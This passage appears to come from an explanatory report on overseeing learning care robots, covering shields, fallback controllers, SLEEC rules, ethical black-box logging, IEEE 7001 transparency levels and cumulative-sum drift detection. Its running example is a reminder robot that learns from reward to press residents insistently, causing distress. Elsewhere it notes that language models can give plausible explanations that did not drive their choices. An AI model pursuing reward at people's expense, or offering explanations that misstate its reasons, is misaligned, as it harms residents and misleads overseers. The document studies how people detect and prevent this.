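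They also limit autonomy according to how a robot learns. A robot with a frozen model, or one that changes only through tested releases, may reach their second-highest level of autonomy. A robot that learns on site must stay one level below that, and one that learns from a fleet must stay two levels below, unless each site controls which changes it accepts. Treating learning as a separate risk is sensible, but these limits ignore what the robot learns. For example, a delivery cart that learns which lift is faster has the same limit as a companion robot that learns which remarks make people comply.

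The effect of limiting a robot's learning depends on when and where the nursing home sets the limit. If the home freezes the policy on the first day, half of all reminders stay insistent and 12 per cent of reminders cause distress. If it freezes the policy after the robot has learned to insist, the share causing distress stays at 19.2 per cent. If it lets the robot learn but caps insistent reminders at 20 per cent, 53 per cent of reminders succeed and 7.2 per cent cause distress. Requiring a review before each change would let a nurse stop the shift towards insistence, but it would also delay helpful changes.

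### Shields

A written limit on a robot's autonomy has no effect unless some mechanism enforces it. In run-time enforcement, software checks the robot's situation or intended action during use and blocks, replaces or adds actions. One common form is a shield, a filter between the learning software and the robot's actions.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it precisely. A policy $\pi$ gives one action for each situation $s$, while a shield $\nabla$ gives the set of actions allowed there. The shielded policy is

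$$\pi_\nabla(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \in \nabla(s) \\ \text{some other action in } \nabla(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \notin \nabla(s) \end{cases}$$

The shield intervenes only when the robot's learned choice is not allowed. A robot that uses Q-learning can then take the allowed action with the highest estimated value in its table.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes shields by when they act. A pre-shield removes forbidden actions before the learner chooses. When the nursing-home robot reaches a resident, the pre-shield removes the insistent reminder, the learner chooses from the remaining actions, and the robot gives the gentle reminder. The software then updates its estimate for the gentle reminder only. A post-shield lets the learner choose first and replaces a forbidden choice with a safe one.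 If the learner picks the insistent reminder and the post-shield substitutes the gentle one, the software must credit the result to the gentle reminder. If it credits the insistent one instead, it will rate the two equally, and the robot may start insisting again once somebody switches off the shield.

An agent that performs well can still need a shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training, whereas with one it broke the rule only a few times and earned high rewards early on.

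But *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that shields often depend on extra knowledge, such as a model of the surroundings, a predefined safe set or an outside supervisor. Knowing what to forbid is easier in the nursing home, because the manufacturer defined insistence as a separate action that a shield can remove. If a robot composes its own sentences, the shield would first have to judge whether a sentence is insistent, and it would sometimes be wrong. The software can also learn the shield from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding*, but collecting that data requires exploration, which the shield is supposed to make safe.

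Shields on robot arms greatly reduce harm but do not eliminate it. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot policy broke safety limits in 52.6 per cent of simulated episodes even after extra training on safe demonstrations. When a real arm moving a carrot met an unexpected obstacle, it completed none of 20 runs without contact when unshielded, and all 20 with a shield. Twenty runs are too few to show that the shield is reliable, because an arm that fails one time in ten would still complete 20 in a row about one time in eight. Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. In simulations for *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a shield cut the collision rate from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent, which is still too high for feeding patients, and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.35 to 50.43 per cent.

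### A simple controller that takes over

In what engineers call the Simplex architecture, software switches control of the whole robot to a simpler program instead of correcting single actions. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a learned, high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee is safe, a simple controller that handles dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches to the simple controller when the learned one might do something unsafe. In the version for mobile robots in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor switches back once the robot is safe and stable.

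The simple controller in the nursing home could be a fixed program that gives one gentle reminder and moves on. The monitor might activate it whenever a resident has already said no that morning. The robot succeeds somewhat less often this way, but the home can test the fixed program fully and then rely on it whatever the learner does.

Finding a safe fallback is hard for a robot that moves or carries things, because a sudden stop can itself cause harm. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a robot arm carrying water. When the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the movement of the liquid into account, the arm needed 0.87 seconds to stop, but the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. With hot tea, the faster stop might scald the patient it was meant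 to protect. A slower stop has to start earlier, so the monitor must detect both the danger and the load in time.

Eide and Holt propose a fixed order for such moments: the robot secures whatever it is holding, announces what is happening, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. Securing the load first suits the tea example, but withdrawing is less suitable if the robot was supporting someone's arm.

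### SLEEC rules and their exceptions

Shields and fallback controllers need rules to enforce, and many rules of care have exceptions. A SLEEC rule expresses social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms as a default robot behaviour with exceptions that begin with "unless". In a method for writing such rules that Beverley Townsend and colleagues published in 2022, ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users start from a principle such as respect for self-determination, find something the robot can observe that stands for it, such as a spoken yes or no, and build the rule around that.

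*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet. One rule covers pauses during training.

| Order | Condition | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Default | It is training time and the patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute |
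| Exception 1 | The patient did fewer repetitions than planned | Encourage the patient |
| Exception 2, which overrides 1 | The robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask on the screen how the patient wants to continue |
| Exception 3, which overrides 2 | The exercises have caused physical problems | Tell the patient that the session is suspended, and alert a nurse |

The software checks the conditions in order until one fails, then takes the action for the last condition that held. A patient who stopped early and has already had encouragement gets the question on the screen. If her knee also hurts, the robot alerts a nurse. But if her knee hurts and she has done all her repetitions, exception 1 fails, so the software never reaches exception 3 and the robot shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical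 problems to the robot's main program.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a different interpretation of the same notation, in which the outermost exception that holds determines what the robot does, even if the earlier ones do not hold. Under this interpretation, the robot would call a nurse for the patient with the sore knee. A hospital that approves written rules therefore also needs to know how the software interprets "unless".

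Calinescu and colleagues describe a well-meant limit that could lead to a death. Their robot supports people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. An early rule required it to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person did not agree, in which case it could not call for four minutes. The exception was meant for someone who has slipped, feels fine and doesn't want an ambulance. But an unconscious person cannot agree, so the rule also stopped the robot from calling for help when it was most needed.

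Software that checks whole sets of rules can expose this problem before anyone gets hurt, but only if someone has listed helping an unresponsive person as something the robot must be able to do. The corrected exception applies only if the person responds and does not agree, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting an answer.

A second check found that the ban on calling conflicted with the smoke alarm rule, which requires a call within two minutes. If the alarm went off soon after a fall, the robot could not obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues removed the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute, but after that minute the rule no longer protects a conscious person's refusal. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would have protected both the refusal and the call about smoke.

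### What the tests of SLEEC@run.time show

De Sanctis and colleagues built software, SLEEC@run.time, that applies such rules while a robot is working. One component translates sensor data into conditions such as "the patient is not exercising". Another runs the rules to determine what the robot must do. A third turns the result into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

They tested it with 750 random combinations of conditions, and the result matched the action that the rules prescribe every time. The delay between a change in conditions and the robot receiving its instruction averaged 76.1 milliseconds and never exceeded 104, which is too short to notice in a conversation. In further tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed below about 300 milliseconds for sets of about 300 clauses. The nine rules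 contain only about two dozen.

The perfect score shows that the software executes its rules faithfully, but not that the rules are good, because the expected answers came from the same nine rules. Showing the next exercise to a patient with a sore knee would have counted as a match. The team checked the content of the rules by interviewing four experts, who proposed a new rule for patients who complain of being tired and refined several others. But all four were computer science researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, whereas a physiotherapist or a patient might have asked about problems such as a sore knee.

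The test also bypassed perception, because the team fed the conditions straight into the software. Some conditions are easy to measure, such as whether the room is at 26 degrees or above, but even a nurse would find it hard to judge whether a patient is "particularly distressed". Evidence from another robot suggests that enforcement tends to fail at perception. Tsai and colleagues report that in 30 trials of a four-legged robot with a safety filter, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

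De Sanctis and colleagues also showed the training rule working on a real humanoid robot, but this prototype does not yet handle time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest in the rule's default.

SLEEC rules can miss emergent behaviour because each rule usually applies to one moment at a time. Any single insistent reminder might be acceptable, even though it is unacceptable for 95 per cent of reminders to be insistent. None of the nine rules limits how often a robot may press the same person over a week. A rule could forbid the robot from insisting if it has already insisted with that resident in the past seven days, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

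*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes a rule that the robot must explain each adaptation within two minutes of making it. This works well for a switch from one setting to another, but the robot has no obvious moment to explain a policy that moves from 50 to 95 per cent insistent reminders over many visits. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which worked out a formal logic for such rules, treats an ethical review of the entire system as essential even when the rules are in place.

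### A therapist's veto and a robot with adjustable character

The European project DREAM, which developed robot therapy for autistic children, planned to give the robot a self-monitoring system that would check its decisions and stop any action that might distress a child. The team judged the technology too immature to build the system, so DREAM's *D6.5 Self-monitoring sub-system* (2019) is a white paper instead. Robots could not yet interpret social situations well enough, and much of the data for recognising emotions came from people acting them out.

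The white paper also raises a problem that better sensors would not solve. In exposure therapy, a patient with a phobia faces what they fear in small steps, so some distress is part of the treatment. A simple rule against causing distress would prevent a robot from providing this therapy. A good limit must therefore distinguish distress that serves a purpose the patient has accepted from distress that merely accompanies a higher reward for the robot, as in the nursing home, where residents never agreed to be upset for the sake of exercise.

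DREAM kept a therapist in charge instead. The robot acted mostly by itself, but the therapist could override any action before the robot carried it out. This solves the problem of missing exceptions, since a therapist can recognise a situation that nobody wrote down. But it requires a therapist's attention throughout every session, which a nursing home could hardly provide for 30 reminders a day.

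Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, tried to build more of that judgement into the software. Their simulated robot reminds an older person to take medicine. The person postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine is still there. It can report this to a care worker at once, record it for later review or remind the person again. Reporting favours the person's health and recording favours self-determination. Another reminder is a compromise, but the robot cannot keep repeating it indefinitely.

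A fixed rule requires the robot to report. The robot may break this rule only if the action is supported by a collection of cases judged by an elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience, and also fits the robot's "character". The character consists of three settings: the weight the robot gives to self-determination, the weight it gives to wellbeing, and how much risk it may take. The more weight it gives to self-determination, the smaller the gain in self-determination needed to justify breaking a rule. A care home could thus adapt the robot to its own values without rewriting every rule.

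This approach is more flexible than a SLEEC rule, which allows only the exceptions that somebody has written down, but it is harder to inspect. A relative can read "unless the patient is in pain, alert a nurse" and object to it, but few people could predict from a risk setting of 0.7 what the robot will do when their father refuses his heart tablets. The robot logs the past cases behind each decision, which helps people review it afterwards. But one practitioner judged all the cases, so changing the settings adjusts how the robot uses that person's opinions without adding anyone else's.

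### Who decides whether the robot may insist?

If the nursing home uses a pre-shield to bar insistent reminders, the share of reminders that cause distress falls from 19.2 to 4 per cent, and the share that lead to exercise falls from 64.25 to 50 per cent. Among 30 residents, about 4.6 fewer become distressed each day and about 4.3 fewer exercise. The shield will enforce this reliably because it only has to remove one of two options. It is much less clear whether residents are better off overall, since exercise may prevent falls, and distress in the morning may pass in ten minutes or affect the rest of the day.

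A complete ban on insistence may also be broader than necessary. Suppose that the same six residents suffer all the distress and that insistence works equally well on everyone. If the home bars insistence only for those six, distress still falls to 4 per cent, but success falls only to 61.4 per cent. About one fewer resident exercises each day, compared with more than four fewer under a complete ban. The home can do this only if it knows who the six are.

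The manufacturer is poorly suited to make this decision because it doesn't know the residents and never has to see them upset. It still makes the decision by default when it supplies a reward that counts only who gets up. The manager knows the residents better but may want good exercise figures. Nurses and physiotherapists can judge how much the exercise matters to each person's health, but they may put safety first. One caregiver in *Which Values Matter* called safety the care team's top priority, while some residents would rather skip exercise and take the risk.

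The resident has the strongest claim to decide whether the robot may insist on exercise, because she gets both the benefit of the exercise and the distress of being pressed. A retired athlete might ask the robot to keep insisting when she refuses, and a complete ban would override her wish. The robot should therefore give a gentle reminder by default and insist only with residents who have asked for it and can withdraw the request at any time. If a resident can no longer decide, a relative or legal representative should decide together with the nurses, based on what the resident used to want and how he or she reacts now.

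The software then has to take into account who made the decision. Tsai and colleagues observe that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request and a model's own inference may all reach a robot as language but should not carry the same authority. In the nursing home, anyone should be able to make the robot stop insisting, but only the resident or the representative should be able to permit it to insist. The learning software should never be able to grant itself that permission on the grounds that a resident got up more often.

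## Recording what the robot does and detecting change

A rule that the robot may insist only with residents who have asked it to is of little use if nobody can find out when it insisted. Nurses see only some of the 30 reminders a day and remember few of them. The robot therefore has to keep a log, and someone has to compare what it does now with what it did when the home approved it.

### What a log must contain

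Suppose the robot arrives in May, and in November a daughter complains that it upset her mother one morning in its first week. An investigator needs seven entries to reconstruct why the robot did so.

| Entry | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 9:10:04 | Nobody can match the log to what a nurse saw |
| Sensor input | Resident seated, no reply heard | If the microphone missed a quiet "no", the robot seems to have ignored it |
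| Possible actions and their probabilities | Gentle 50%, insistent 50% | A random try looks like a habit |
| Chosen action | Insistent | The event itself is missing |
| Model version | Release 4.2, local policy after 96 reminders | The investigator tests the wrong policy |
| Reward | 1 | Nobody can tell what the robot learned from the event |
| Human override | Nurse sent the robot away at 9:12 | The nurse's help looks like the robot's success |

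The last two entries need to be read together. If a nurse sends the robot away and helps the upset resident out of her chair, the software still receives a reward of 1 because the resident got up, and it becomes slightly more likely to insist. An investigator can spot this error only if the log contains both the reward and the override. The list of possible actions should also include any that a shield removed. Otherwise, a robot that would have insisted but was blocked looks the same in the log as one that selected a gentler action.

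The model version matters most for a robot that learns. With a fixed program, an investigator can replay the sensor data recorded in May to the robot in November and get the same behaviour. But the reminder robot now insists 95 per cent of the time, so a replay in November would suggest that insisting was already its habit when it dealt with the mother in May, when in fact it was about as likely to insist as not.

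The manufacturer's version number does not solve this, because the robot ran release 4.2 on both dates and only its local policy changed. For a robot this simple, the log can include the whole policy, which is little more than a count of successes and failures for each reminder. A large neural network takes up far more space, so the manufacturer would have to archive each version and the log would refer to the archived copy. If an outside supplier runs the language model and later withdraws it, the home may be unable to replay anything, even if it knows the model's name.

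*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a log requires in practice. Its example is Oralytics, an app whose learning software decides twice a day whether to send a person at risk of dental disease a prompt about brushing. The software updates its policy every Sunday, so one participant's 70 days span about ten policies. Trella and colleagues want research teams to save every update, the data used for it, the versions of the code, and the probability of each action at each decision.

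Oralytics also has a fallback. If any step in choosing the prompts fails, the software sends each one with a probability of 50 per cent. This keeps prompts going to the participant, but the log needs to record when it happens. Otherwise, an analyst could mistake a week of software failure for a week in which the software had learned to send prompts with that probability.

### The ethical black box

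An ethical black box is a recorder that stores a robot's sensor data, actions and decisions so that people can investigate incidents. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed one for every robot, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. Sensor data alone would not be enough. In driverless cars, for example, simple recorders showed investigators what went wrong but not why, according to *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, published by IEEE SA, the standards body of the engineering association IEEE.

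Later work made the proposal more concrete. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what a recorder for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, should store: images, sound, touches, movements, speech, battery level, network status, position and the robot's high-level decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds the internal state of any software that checks the robot's actions against ethical rules. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) proposes also recording what the human operator does.

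*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard, version 0.1. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. The draft has three types of record.

| Record | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | Robot's name, manufacturer and responsible person; optionally its version, serial number and operator |
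| Data data | One | Number of robot records, with the date and time of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Robot's clock time; optionally motor positions, sensor values, sound, images, commands, replies and decisions with reasons |

The robot might store motor positions every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and commands whenever somebody gives one. It records each decision with a number and, if available, a reason. *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021), Winfield's earlier sketch of the software, gives the example of a small wheeled robot that turns left by 40 degrees to avoid an obstacle on its right.

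The draft works better for a robot that bumps into somebody than for one that learns to pester people. Recording the robot's version is optional, and the box holds only one metadata record, so the standard fields cannot show that the version changed halfway through the log. The draft also has no field for the reward or for the actions the robot rejected. Manufacturers could put all of this into a field the draft leaves free for their own use, but some might not, or might use different formats, which defeats the purpose of a standard.

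When the box is full, it overwrites the oldest robot data. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues note that flight recorders keep 17 to 25 hours of data and some car recorders only 30 seconds. That is enough to investigate a crash, but the reminder robot took about six days to learn that insisting worked better, and the daughter complained after six months. The home could keep two logs, one of images and sound that is deleted after a day, and one kept for longer with a 200-character line for each reminder, which would take up only about two megabytes a year.

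*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) covers only the data and their format. Winfield called it incomplete for that reason and promised further versions, but none seems to have appeared. Other teams have built their own recorders. The one in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) runs on a cheap single-board computer. A configuration file sets which data it collects, so engineers can move it to another robot with little new code.

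### What investigators learned from staged accidents

A recorder is useful only if investigators can work out from it what happened. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues first tried this on paper, with an invented woman called Rose who falls in her kitchen while her robot wanders about and fails to call for help. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's network, that its sensors gave faulty readings, and that it repeatedly asked Rose aloud for help with the connection. She probably didn't understand the problem. The cleaner mentions that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week, which explains the faulty sensors. The investigators need both the log and the cleaner's account to conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm.

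The team then staged the accident with a real Pepper robot in April 2022. Five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the injured resident, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager, and only the one playing the resident knew the plot. Two volunteers from Oxford investigated. Winfield reports that they correctly deduced the robot's role from the log and from sometimes unreliable witnesses, but he withheld the details so that the team could reuse the plot.

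*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a staged accident, the third, which took place in February 2024. It involved a powered arm exoskeleton designed for rehabilitation, although the scenario was set in a warehouse. Five students played the wearer, a co-worker, a supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic, and a roboticist from the project played the manufacturer's expert. Carl Macrae, an authority on accidents in aviation and health care, led the two-person investigation. The recorder stored 12 values every second, including muscle signals and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

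In the plot, Paul, who wears the exoskeleton, quarrels with his co-worker Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul then carries on alone against his manager's advice. A box falls on his face, and he later says the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

The investigators used the log to resolve the second accident in Paul's favour. All its values dropped to zero when he fell, and they concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. Without the log, they would have had to weigh Paul's word against his manager's, knowing that Paul was injured and had broken a safety rule. Witnesses provided the other facts, including that he was working without a supervisor.

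The log was much less helpful in investigating the quarrel. It showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggests that Paul did not push Mike. But a fault that day had prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle signals, so the investigators could not be confident.

Even the finding about the power loss is uncertain. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence, but they also report that a row of zeros could mean a fault in the recorder. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The organisers knew the investigators were right about the power because they had disconnected it themselves. A real investigator would not have that confirmation, and would have more reason to suspect a fault because the recorder had already lost some of its data that day.

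The two investigators found the muscle and control data hard to read and wanted software that could plot or replay it. They also wished they had looked at the log before the interviews, so they could have asked better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading, since it records only part of what happened.

These exercises show that investigators can use a log to correct a witness's plausible but false account. They do not show how often this will happen, because no second team investigated the same accident without the log, and the people who invented the black box also organised the tests. The exoskeleton's accident was a malfunction, and so was the robot's part in Rose's accident. The investigators did not have to find out what a robot had learned over several weeks, which would be a far harder test of the recorder.

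### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a standard for measuring how transparent an autonomous system is. IEEE (2022) lists it as active and names Winfield as chair of the group that wrote it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has separate scales from 0 to 5 for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Two of the scales directly concern logs and explanations.

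| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings and plays them back |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The log also contains high-level decisions and follows an open or industry standard |
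| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | The log also contains the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also supply tools to visualise the log |

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A robot with a decent manual and no log could therefore comply, so a care home should ask what level the robot reaches for each group. Level 5 for investigators would have helped the two investigators who struggled to read the exoskeleton's data.

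The draft uses an invented hospital cleaning robot as an example and concludes that level 3 is enough for investigators, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, the reminder robot needs at least level 4. Even level 4 would not be sufficient, because no level explicitly requires the log to contain the policy or the reward. An investigator in November could be unable to reproduce a decision from May even if the robot met level 5.

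### Are a robot's explanations records of its decisions?

Level 3 for users requires the robot to explain itself. Those explanations can also be saved as the reasons that level 4 for investigators requires, if the software produces them from the same steps as the decision. For example, if a SLEEC rule made the robot call a nurse, the software can report which condition held and which action followed. That explanation is as reliable as the rest of the log.

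A language model that writes an explanation after the robot has acted offers no such guarantee. If a resident asks the reminder robot why it keeps standing there, a language model might reply that exercise is good for her balance. Exercise does help balance, but the robot insisted because insisting had earned more reward. The same doubt applies when one language model both chooses the action and explains it, because it can give a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected the choice.

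Winfield and colleagues report that the group drafting IEEE 7001 argued over whether a system should interpret the information it provides. Some information is useful only with an interpretation, but one generated by the system can introduce bias or error. They also cite a study in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. In a nursing home, a fluent and kindly explanation might well reassure a relative more than a table of probabilities, even if the explanation was wrong.

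Investigators should therefore treat a generated explanation as something the robot said, not as evidence of why it acted. They should still log it, because it may have misled somebody. They can test the explanation if they have the saved model and the original input. For example, if the robot says it insisted because the resident looked sleepy, they can change "sleepy" to "alert" and run the decision 100 times. If the robot still insists about 95 times, sleepiness made no difference.

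### Detecting a change with the cumulative sum test

A log helps after a complaint, but many residents won't complain. The home can also check the log continuously for signs that the robot has changed. The cumulative sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, does this with very little arithmetic.

The home chooses a normal rate and a changed rate that it wants to notice. After each reminder, the software compares how probable the new observation $x_t$ is under the changed rate, $P_1$, with how probable it is under the normal rate, $P_0$. It adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running sum:

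$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P_1(x_t)}{P_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

An observation raises the sum if it fits the changed rate better, and lowers it otherwise. The sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot lower it so far that a later change goes unnoticed. When the sum reaches a threshold, here 4, the software raises an alarm.

Suppose that the robot switches abruptly from 50 to 95 per cent insistent reminders, perhaps after an update. The home can watch the share of insistent reminders, with 50 per cent as the normal rate and 80 per cent as the changed one. Each insistent reminder then adds $\ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.47$, and each gentle one subtracts 0.92. After the switch, the average gain per reminder is

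$$0.95 \times 0.47 - 0.05 \times 0.92 \approx 0.40$$

The sum therefore reaches 4 after about $4/0.40 = 10$ reminders, in the middle of the first morning.

The home could instead monitor distress, testing a rate of 12 per cent against one of 20 per cent. Each reminder that distresses a resident adds 0.51 to the sum, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.095. At the actual rate of 19.2 per cent, the sum rises by an average of 0.021 per reminder. Dividing the threshold of 4 by the unrounded figure gives a delay of about 190 reminders, or more than six days. The true average delay is shorter, about 140 reminders, because the sum cannot fall below zero. Over those 140 reminders, the robot upsets residents about ten more times than it would have before the switch.

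| | Watching insistent reminders | Watching distress |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rate | 50% | 12% |
| Changed rate to notice | 80% | 20% |
| Actual rate after the switch | 95% | 19.2% |
| Average gain per reminder | 0.40 | 0.021 |
| Threshold divided by average gain | 10 reminders | 190 reminders |
| Average interval between false alarms | 440 reminders | 2,700 reminders |

Monitoring the robot's actions reveals a change sooner than monitoring distress, because the share of insistent reminders rises by 45 percentage points and distress by only seven. The log also contains every action, whereas a person or a sensor has to detect distress. If the sensors miss half the cases, both recorded distress rates halve, and detecting the change takes about 410 reminders instead of 190. But an alarm about actions shows only that the robot behaves differently. If the residents had asked for insistence, the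 change would be welcome, so the home still needs to monitor distress.

### False alarms, slow drift and few residents

Even if the robot has not changed, the sum will sometimes reach 4 by chance. For insistent reminders, this happens about once in 440 reminders, or every two weeks, which is often enough for staff to stop taking the alarm seriously. Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 reduces false alarms to about one in 3,200 reminders, or fewer than one every three months, and increases the delay after a switch only from ten reminders to 15. For distress, the same change adds about 95 reminders to the delay, or more than three days, so each test should have its own threshold.

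These figures assume that the outcome of each reminder is independent of the others. In a nursing home, a stomach bug or a noisy night can upset a whole corridor on the same morning, which causes more false alarms than calculated. A distress alarm may also reflect a real increase in distress that the robot did not cause, for example after new residents with advanced dementia move in.

Slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden switch. With rates of 50 and 80 per cent, the sum tends to fall as long as fewer than 66 per cent of reminders are insistent. If the share rises from 50 per cent by one point a week, it takes 16 weeks to reach that level. Alarms become more frequent as the share rises, but staff who have got used to false alarms may dismiss them. With a threshold of 4, there is about one alarm every three days when the share is 60 per cent.

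Updating the normal rate can also hide slow drift. If the home resets the rate each month to the previous month's average, a robot that becomes slightly more insistent every month may never look unusual. The home should base the normal rate on the behaviour it approved, and change the rate only when someone approves a new version.

Testing each resident separately can be slow, because each gets only one reminder a day. If distress is spread evenly, each test would need about 190 days by the same division. But if the same six residents have all the distress, each of them is upset on 96 per cent of mornings after the switch, and their tests raise an alarm after about eight days. Their tests would probably have raised an alarm even before the switch, since these six were already upset on 60 per cent of mornings when the robot used both reminders equally.

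Thirty separate tests produce the same total number of false alarms as one combined test with the same settings, because each receives only a thirtieth of the reminders. Running both about doubles the false alarms, but it lets the home detect a change that hurts a few residents badly as well as one that troubles everyone a little. The separate tests require the home to keep a record of each resident's distress.

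### The objection that logs are surveillance

A robot that records everything useful to an investigator also records people in their own home. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) expected a home robot's black box to store video, voice recordings and data from sensors around the flat. Residents with dementia may not understand that they are being recorded, and they cannot easily move elsewhere if they dislike it. A log of overrides also shows which nurse was in which room and when, and a manager could use it to count how often each nurse sent the robot away. Nurses who know this may hesitate to stop the robot, which would make the residents less safe.

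Some caregivers nevertheless want records. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), one participant said that hospitals need systems to track a robot's deliveries accurately, and another asked who is accountable if a robot malfunctions while moving a patient. These answers support only part of what a black box might store, because tracking deliveries is much less intrusive than filming bedrooms.

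One reply to the objection is to store less data, which data protection lawyers call data minimisation. The test for insistent reminders needs only the type of each reminder, which means 30 entries a day with no names, and it also detects the switch fastest. For this purpose, the home loses almost nothing by leaving out sound and images. Someone investigating a single incident loses more, because if the log contains only "no reply heard", nobody can check whether the resident said no. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues wanted social robots that take spoken commands to record both the raw sound and the recognised text.

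The home can also hide identities. TUM's *More transparency in the human-robot interaction* describes a recorder that the Technical University of Munich developed for its nursing robot GARMI. It logs all interactions and displays them in a virtual, anonymised form, so an investigator can see how the robot moved without seeing the patient's face. Skerlj, Braun and colleagues designed it with social scientists, ethicists and lawyers (*Data Recording for Responsible Robotics*, 2023), and University of Vienna's *New Publication* (2023) adds that it can help to meet legal requirements for medical devices. But full anonymity would prevent the home from finding the six residents who are upset every morning. It would also be hard to maintain among 30 people who keep regular hours, because any nurse would recognise the resident who sits by the window at ten past nine. A better compromise would be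 to replace names with codes and have somebody outside the ward hold the key.

The recorder in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* stores its data on a memory card in the device, which keeps the data out of the manufacturer's reach. But a fire or a fall down the stairs could destroy the log along with the robot, and a home that fears a complaint could dispose of the card. The manufacturer also would not notice if robots in 40 homes all started giving insistent reminders in the same month. To make such a change visible, each home could send the manufacturer a weekly count of these reminders without any personal data.

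Rules on access to the log deal with misuse by the home itself. In aviation, as Winfield, Winkle and colleagues explain, information collected in major accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. Many airlines also separate their safety teams from line management so that staff can speak openly. A nursing home could apply the same rule to overrides, barring managers from using them to assess nurses. But a strict version of the rule would disadvantage some families, because it would also prevent an injured resident from using the log in court. It would be fairer to keep the log from the nurses' managers but let the resident, or her representative, obtain the entries about her.

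The home might go further and leave the nurse's name out of the log. An investigator would then know that somebody sent the robot away at 9:12 but not whom to ask. In the exoskeleton case, the investigators could not tell from the log why Paul was working alone, and found out only by talking to the people who had been there.

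## The responsible person and what a human can oversee

An alarm about insistent reminders helps residents only if somebody reads it and acts on it. This is the job of the responsible person, a named human with the duty, competence and authority to watch a robot's behaviour and to restrict or stop it. This person must also know what the robot does, have time to monitor it, and be accountable for the outcome.

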